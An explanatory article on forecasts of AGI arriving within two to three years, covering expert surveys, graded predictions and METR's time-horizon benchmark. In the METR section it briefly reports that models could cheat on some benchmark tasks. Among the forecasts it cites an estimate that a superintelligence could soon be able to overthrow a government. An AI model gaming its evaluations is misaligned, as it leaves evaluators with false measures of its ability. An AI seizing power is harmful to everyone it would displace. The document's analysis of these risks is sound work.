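# AI timelines of two to three years: the dispute over long tasks, reliability and missing skills

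## What a forecast of two to three years claims

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how expert forecasts moved over about five years from the middle of the century toward the near term. As of December 2026, some heads of AI companies and some well-known forecasters expect human-level or better AI within two to three years. Other researchers, often with the same training and the same data, think that is far too early. The dispute is more about what models would still have to do than about what they have done recently. They would have to stay on course through weeks of work, get it right often enough that nobody has to check, and learn a job the way a new employee does.

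### From text predictor to agent

The systems in question are large language models. These are neural networks, which amount to very large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The network learns grammar, facts about the world and programming languages because they all help with prediction.

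In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Because a training run involves a huge number of attempts, scoring has to be quick and automatic. This suits verifiable tasks, such as writing code that comes with tests or solving maths problems with known answers. Deciding which research question to spend the next six months on is a judgment task, with no quick, clear check. Developers do train on judgment tasks too, using human ratings or a second model as grader, but those scores tend to be slower to collect or easier to game. Models therefore tend to improve fastest on verifiable tasks, and a good part of the timelines dispute is about how far that improvement extends to other tasks.

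After training, a model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. During a job, the model works from its context window, which holds a limited amount of text, such as instructions, files and a record of the work so far. After six months at a firm, an employee knows whom to ask and which part of the code tends to break. But a model starting its thousandth task for the firm has the same weights as on its first, plus any notes left by a person or an earlier run of the model. Continual learning would let a model make lasting improvements from that kind of experience without a new training run by the developer.

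For longer jobs, developers run the model in a loop, as an agent. The model picks an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and picks the next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory files and standing instructions. If the record of the work outgrows the context window, the scaffold has to drop or summarise the older parts, and the model continues from what remains.

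Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four drivers of AI progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, agent scaffolding and test-time compute (letting a model spend more computation on reasoning before it answers). In March 2025 he argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he judged that so far they had. A stall in one would slow progress but would not by itself stop the others.

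### Milestones that people run together

From here on, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Usage varies a lot, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. Their own, systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, is close to the one in OpenAI's charter. Another, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, compares a model with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

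The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely given up the word. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts narrower milestones, and the group's 2026 updates put them in terms of what a company would choose:

- Automated Coder. A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it. This covers programming and nothing else.
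- Superhuman AI Researcher. In the wording of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world without AI. Such a system needs research taste, skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying, as well as code.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. The system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The working test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

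Automation of the whole economy is even further away. It includes physical work, so it needs robots and factories as well as software, and it needs customers and governments to accept it.

These milestones need not arrive together. A company could fully automate AI research before reaching AGI if its system were a superhuman AI researcher but a mediocre lawyer. The AI Futures Project calls its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

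Suppose a researcher and an economist both expect that by 2030 some AI company will have a system able to do most desk jobs as well as the people who hold them. The researcher forecasts "AGI by 2030". The economist forecasts "no major labor impact until 2045", because firms would still have to rebuild their procedures around the system and regulators would have to let them. Sarma and colleagues use this pair of dates to make the point that both people can be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity similarly came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did, and capable AI might help with its own rollout, so the lag could be shorter than fifteen years.

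Real disputes are usually partly about words and partly about substance. In November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, in 2027. These dates are thirteen years apart, but they are for different events. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also records both men's estimates of the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI that improves AI) will yield systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They still disagree, mainly about whether AI research done by AI is self-reinforcing, but by much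 less than the two dates suggest.

The shortest forecasts are mostly about what will exist inside an AI company. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Their forecast could come true even if most offices have changed little by then.

### The short-timeline argument and where people doubt it

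Different forecasters put the case differently, but most versions run through four steps.

1. The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish keeps growing at something like its recent pace.
2. That growth carries over from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to real work.
3. AI that can do real technical work speeds up AI research, so the next generation of AI arrives sooner.
4. Faster research closes whatever gaps in ability remain along the way.

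The usual measure of ability on long tasks is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. With a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would double six times in two years, growing by a factor of 64. An agent that can handle one day's work would then be able to handle about three months' worth. With the earlier estimate of 5.5 months, the factor is about 20, and the same agent would be able to handle roughly one month's work.

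The doubt is whether an agent can stay coherent over weeks. On day fifteen of a month-long project, it has to know what it decided on day three and why. It also has to notice if an early assumption has turned out to be false, perhaps long after the original text dropped out of its context window. Progress on tasks that take hours may or may not be good evidence that it can do this.

Forecasters with short timelines identified the same skill, long-horizon agency. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described it as doing tasks that take many steps and continuing to make progress over very large numbers of steps. He recalled that around the time they began writing the scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo felt that models were already very good at most other things and mainly needed training in this skill. The two camps agree that the skill was missing but disagree about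 whether more training of the current kind supplies it.

There is some evidence that progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. The same April update said coding agents had exploded in usefulness and popularity, and its three authors thought this might be an even bigger shift than the one on benchmarks. But a popular agent can still fail often. Whether people can leave it to work unsupervised depends on its reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds on tasks of a given kind. If an agent fails at one job in five and nobody can tell in advance which one, a person has to check all five, and for some kinds of work checking takes nearly as long as doing the job.

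heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report from February 2026, gives that report's finding that performance was still uneven and unreliable overall: general-purpose models could excel in complex settings and then fail at counting objects. That verdict predates the models of autumn 2026, so it cannot settle how reliable they are. Success rates on real tasks would be better evidence than either popularity or a general verdict.

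The evidence that AI speeds up AI research got much stronger in November 2026, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

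The qualifier "well-defined tasks" is important. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which leaves open how far the finding applies to messier work. Research involves a lot of such work. According to the AI Futures Project, automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, but further gains in coding eventually help less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Progress then depends a lot on choosing the right experiments, which takes judgment.

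Mathematics has become the test case for this argument. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that AI systems were starting to automate proof, but that "there is currently very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Ord and replies that AI had just solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, without any such ability. Patel adds that mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works, so trying huge numbers of recipes would be worth far more to them than working through random conjectures is to mathematicians.

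This is a good reply, since it changes the question from whether models have research taste to how much of it AI research requires. It is probably weakest on computing power. Unlike a failed proof attempt, a failed experiment on a large model can use up a noticeable share of a company's computing power, and when it does, taste in choosing experiments matters again. For a related reason, Erdil doubts that better AI, working with a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, can keep finding large improvements for long enough to set off an explosion.

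The last claim is that the remaining gaps will close along the way. Kokotajlo told Patel that limitations such as data inefficiency (needing far more examples than a person needs) will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is automated. Learning on the job is a natural reason to doubt this. If AI systems must be able to learn from experience as people do before they can take over research, automated research cannot be what gives them that ability.

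In the AI Futures Project's post of December 2025, Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency as the two limitations of current AI that seemed especially plausible to him, but he questioned whether automating AI research needs either. A company could pool data on what its deployed agents encounter, keep very large files of notes, update the weights regularly and quickly build new training tasks. This might well be enough for work inside an AI company, which controls the training and has the data, but it is less likely to be enough for work in an accountant's office.

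Settling one of the four doubts does not settle the others. An agent could follow a plan for a month and still fail at one project in five. It could finish every well-specified job but be unable to judge which jobs were worth doing, or do both well but learn nothing about the firm over a year. Patel accepts some of these doubts but still expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to a reader who objected that daily use of AI in a real job looked nothing like the essay's picture. He agreed that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, and said that anyone who looks at a system like GPT-6 and thinks it can automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong".

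The argument requires every step to hold, so a person can find each step likely and still find the conclusion less likely than not. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 41%.

How much each doubt matters also depends on the milestone. Coherence and reliability already matter for the Automated Coder, because no company would replace its programmers with agents that lose track of what they are doing or need constant checking. A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs judgment, but might not need to learn on the job if Kokotajlo's substitutes work. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would need to learn, because Sarma and colleagues include adapting to new situations and learning new skills among the tasks on which it must match those experts.

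## What forecasters and researchers expect, and how they have scored

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his range earlier in the year was three to five years, though other outlets quote longer ranges. On Kanchwala's figures, the window moved from about 2029–2031 to about 2028–2029 within months.

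At Davos in January 2025, according to Kanchwala, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei predicted that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. That means between January 2027 and January 2028, so this will be one of the first forecasts of something close to AGI that can clearly be proved wrong. His bar is lower than Hassabis's, since a system could outdo almost everyone at almost everything and still not discover general relativity.

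Among people who don't run AI companies, the dates are further apart. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. He told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and otherwise perhaps 2028 or 2029. Erdil gives the explosion at most about a 20% chance. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is 2040, which looks like a big move toward an earlier date. When he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in 2025, the first segment was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

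Patel has also shortened his timeline. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. One of his guests that month was Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

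Among the sceptics, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects human-level AI to take about a decade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known public predictions, lists his forecast as still open. METR's November report on Anthropic led some people to shorten their timelines, but Mowshowitz (2026), who collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, found that many others were still sceptical.

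Opinion has also swung the other way. Around the start of 2026 the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded a video on why so many experts had longer timelines than a year before, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin (2026) was not entirely convinced by the new mood either, and in July judged the year's evidence less decisive than it first looked. It's reasonable to update on news, but a forecaster whose estimate can move by several years on a few months of news probably never had good grounds for choosing between, say, 2028 and 2031.

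### Surveys, and what the wording does to them

All of these people chose to state a date in public. Surveys also reach researchers who would never volunteer one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and it asked about human-level AI in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
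- Full automation of labour: for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The pooled answers reached a 50% chance in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation. Taken literally, these dates are inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. The survey's wording doesn't really support this, because it concerns whether machines *could* do the job, not whether anyone has installed them, but respondents may still have read it that way. Or perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture the hardest job they can think of, while "every task" stays abstract. AI Impacts had seen the same gap in earlier rounds and also noted that individuals disagreed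 a lot.

The wording of the question has a subtler effect on the estimated date. Some respondents gave the chance that the milestone would arrive by a stated year, while others gave the year in which the chance would reach a stated level, such as 50%. Both questions are about the same belief, yet Sarma and colleagues report that such framing can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same.

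Analysing the survey answers adds further uncertainty. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get a single median, an analyst has to fit a full curve to each person's three points and then combine thousands of curves, and both steps involve judgement. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and preferred to give a range, with full automation most likely becoming feasible between 2048 and 2103.

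The 2047 figure was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous survey, which AI Impacts had run fourteen months before. An estimate that moves 13 years in fourteen months, and 69 years with a change of wording, can't settle whether to expect AGI in 2028 or 2035. The survey does show that a timeline of two to three years was not the typical view among researchers in 2023, though it wasn't a fringe view either, since the same pooled answers gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027.

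AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, and the results came out in 2026. Todd highlights the researchers' median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind. That is seven years later than the 2023 respondents' date for AI beating people at every task, which presumably includes mathematics. The samples differ, so the two dates don't strictly contradict each other, but they are another sign that many respondents hadn't thought their dates through.

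People who argue against short timelines often cite a different survey. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

This is good evidence that most of those researchers thought something was missing. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the question didn't specify a date. A researcher could expect the missing idea to arrive in 2027 and still answer "very unlikely". It also isn't clear what respondents counted as a current approach. Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks, for example, might count as more scaling or as something new.

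Researchers' expectations seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed on timelines, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Company staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they often chose to work there because they already expected a lot from AI, and many own shares. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Since it is a petition, it doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed.

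Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, tend to be more cautious than AI specialists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. For scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to only 18%.

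Two newer sources address the vagueness by asking only questions whose answers can later be checked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month on questions such as what score AI will reach on a given benchmark by a given date. Metaculus, a website, lets anyone enter a probability on questions with written rules for how they resolve. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on its questions about "weak" and "strong" AGI have gone from around 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the rules include robotics. Clear rules also make the questions narrower, so a system could pass every test on a Metaculus list and still do a job such as accounting poorly.

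### Forecasts that have come due

In October 2026 Todd compared a set of forecasts, many from LEAP and some his own, with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made a similar comparison in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* for a survey about the end of 2025.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Result | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
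| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with checkable answers), end of 2025 | 40% (median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple computer-use tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (median) | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (computer security challenges), end of 2025 | 62% (median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
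| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |

Every forecast in the table that missed underestimated AI progress. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, so the typical forecaster was further off. In August 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but models came within three points of that in about thirteen months.

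The forecasts in the Epoch AI rows look much more accurate, though, including one about the same benchmark. It is therefore too simple to say that forecasters underestimate AI, since some were close when asked about the next year or so.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Second, he misread how benchmark scores grow. When ability improves at a steady rate, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A benchmark score can therefore barely move for a year and then rise quickly, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed.

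Cotra also underestimated AI progress, and not for the first time. In January 2026 her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she had raised her guess to over 100 hours.

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the surveyed researchers' median forecast, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

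Forecasters did well on economic questions. Most expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been little.

Company leaders overestimated the pace of AI progress, which other forecasters had underestimated. The site AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four of them as misses. Three of the misses were recent forecasts by company leaders: Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that it would be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one hit, on a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, came from a bet between two researchers. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so its hit rate of one in five is a poor guide to the accuracy of the average forecast.

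Todd judges the company leaders less harshly, writing that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. The two verdicts are compatible, because a forecast that comes true a year late has missed its deadline but is only modestly wrong about timing. That defence works better for Amodei's claim about code than for Musk's. Musk's claim is the closest of the three to a forecast of AGI, and a year after its deadline people still disagree about when it will come true.

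The fourth miss is older. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast on headcount, which is a bit unfair, since Hinton's reasoning was about skill at reading scans. The case is still useful because the forecast failed in the step from software reading scans well to hospitals needing fewer radiologists.

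The scenario *AI 2027* did better than most. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. By July, with more data, they had raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but Todd's figure of 70–90%, from the same group's later update, is similar. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The group's newer forecasting model was also too slow in at least one respect. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report three months later.

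No type of forecaster has been shown to be reliably best. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public were the slowest, and that AI experts were somewhat better. But in a large 2022 tournament that covered many subjects besides AI, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups of experts and superforecasters was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

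The institute warns that many of the tournament's questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which flatters trend lines. With AI there is the further problem of which trend to extend, and that is exactly where Todd went wrong. (AI systems are themselves now good at this kind of work. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is about a standard test of forecasting, and parity came sooner than the institute's trend line had implied.)

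### From a benchmark score to a date for AGI

The size of forecasters' error on one kind of task doesn't carry over to all others, so AGI forecasts can't be corrected by the same factor as benchmark forecasts. The researchers in the December 2024 survey expected to wait about 29 years for the maths result, but it took 21 months, so their estimate was roughly 17 times too long. If the 2023 respondents' expected wait for machines that beat people at every task had been too long by the same factor, those machines would have arrived in early 2025, and they didn't.

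The misses are also less independent than they look, because FrontierMath, competitive programming, time horizons and the Millennium problem all depend on verifiable tasks and all gained from the same acceleration after 2024. A forecaster who expected the old trend to continue would have got all of them wrong. The four or five misses are therefore closer to one large piece of evidence that progress on verifiable tasks has been faster than nearly everyone expected, and that people who predicted an early plateau were wrong. This mainly supports the first of the four steps in the short-timeline argument, that the tasks agents can finish keep getting longer. It gives much less support to the second, that this growth carries over to real work.

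The lack of economic disruption so far is only weak evidence for the sceptics, because both sides predicted it. Todd expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, even though he thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Someone who expects full automation in 2040 would also have predicted little disruption in 2026.

Forecasts of measures that fall between benchmark scores and economy-wide outcomes would be more useful. The closest in the table is probably the share of work tasks done with AI help, and those forecasts were only a little low. But that share measures how much people use AI, not how independently it works, since it includes a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email. Nobody has yet scored a forecast of AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Without them, nobody can check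 whether a person's claims like "70% by 2029" come true about 70% of the time.

Todd's rule offers a rough correction for company leaders' forecasts. It turns a forecast of six months into six to 18 months, but he derived it from short-range claims, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to longer ones. If the delay grows in proportion to the forecast, Hassabis's two to three years becomes two to nine, or late 2028 to 2035. If leaders are up to a year late however far ahead they forecast, it becomes two to four, or late 2028 to late 2030.

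## How long a task models can finish: the time-horizon benchmark

Most of the evidence that AI agents can finish longer and longer tasks comes from one series of measurements by METR. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It enlarged its set of tasks in January and November 2026. By November, the time horizon of the newest models had reached about a work week, up from roughly an hour in early 2025.

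### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one of the longer tasks, which takes a human programmer about eight hours. The agent has to write custom code for graphics chips as part of trade-execution software, without breaking any existing features.

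METR then pays people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in the relevant field, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one slow attempt counts for less. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

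Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold and runs it six times on every task, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

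Setting p to 0.8 in the same curve and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon (1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Those are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.41. With that value, the curve predicts that the model has a 56% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and a 33% chance of finishing a 40-hour one.

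The time horizon is measured in human working time, though people often misread it as the agent's running time. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. An agent that finishes a 40-hour task may have worked for less than a day, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't show that an agent can stay on task for a week of running time.

The time-horizon benchmark gives some evidence about how models handle long chains of work, because METR excludes tasks that anyone could trivially split up. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

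A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks the agent reliably completed could safely hand those over.

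METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, though that would be closer to what an employer wants to know. To measure one, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short and almost all free of faults. If 2% of tasks were scored wrongly, even a perfect agent would appear to fall short of 99%.

### From minutes to a work week

The original paper estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. It found that models' 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds. The 80% horizons followed a similar trend but were roughly five times shorter. A year later, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, so 80% horizons had grown somewhat more slowly.

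In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the first set of tasks with a larger one. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives time horizons measured on this second set.

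| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
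| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too few long tasks |

Changing the tasks gave METR two estimates for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of a later version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of the changes to the new mix of tasks and to random noise, and only a small part to new testing software. A difference of less than about a factor of two between two models probably doesn't mean much.

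The estimated pace of progress changed less, but it depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days on both sets of tasks. Counting from 2023, it doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. Counting from 2024, it doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones.

By then, few of the benchmark's tasks were still too hard for the best models, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". Cotra, who gave the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she took the results on individual tasks seriously. The set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. When METR added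 Claude Mythos Preview in May, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, too few to distinguish a 20-hour time horizon from a 60-hour one. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published new measurements on a third set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and some would take people far longer, by METR's estimate, than anything in the original set. METR also tested models on a few judgment tasks, and the models still did worse than people.

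On tasks with checkable results, progress had continued at about the same fast pace. According to figures relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold per year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old seven-month doubling time.

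A rough check supports the new rate. The time horizon grew from one hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, to 40 hours in November 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or about one every four months. If it had doubled every seven months, it would not have reached 40 hours until early 2028. The two results come from different sets of tasks, so the check isn't precise enough to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of four, but seven months is far too slow to fit them.

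By the same arithmetic, Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 now looks a bit high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the new rate, though a stronger model released in the meantime could still exceed 100 hours.

The new horizons also depend more on guesses about how long tasks take people. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates. To time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each, and some of them would fail.

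### Whether progress has sped up

A constant doubling time appears as a straight line when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In its March 2025 paper, METR found that such a line fitted the data much better than steady growth in hours per year or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date. Even if growth is exponential, the doubling time can change.

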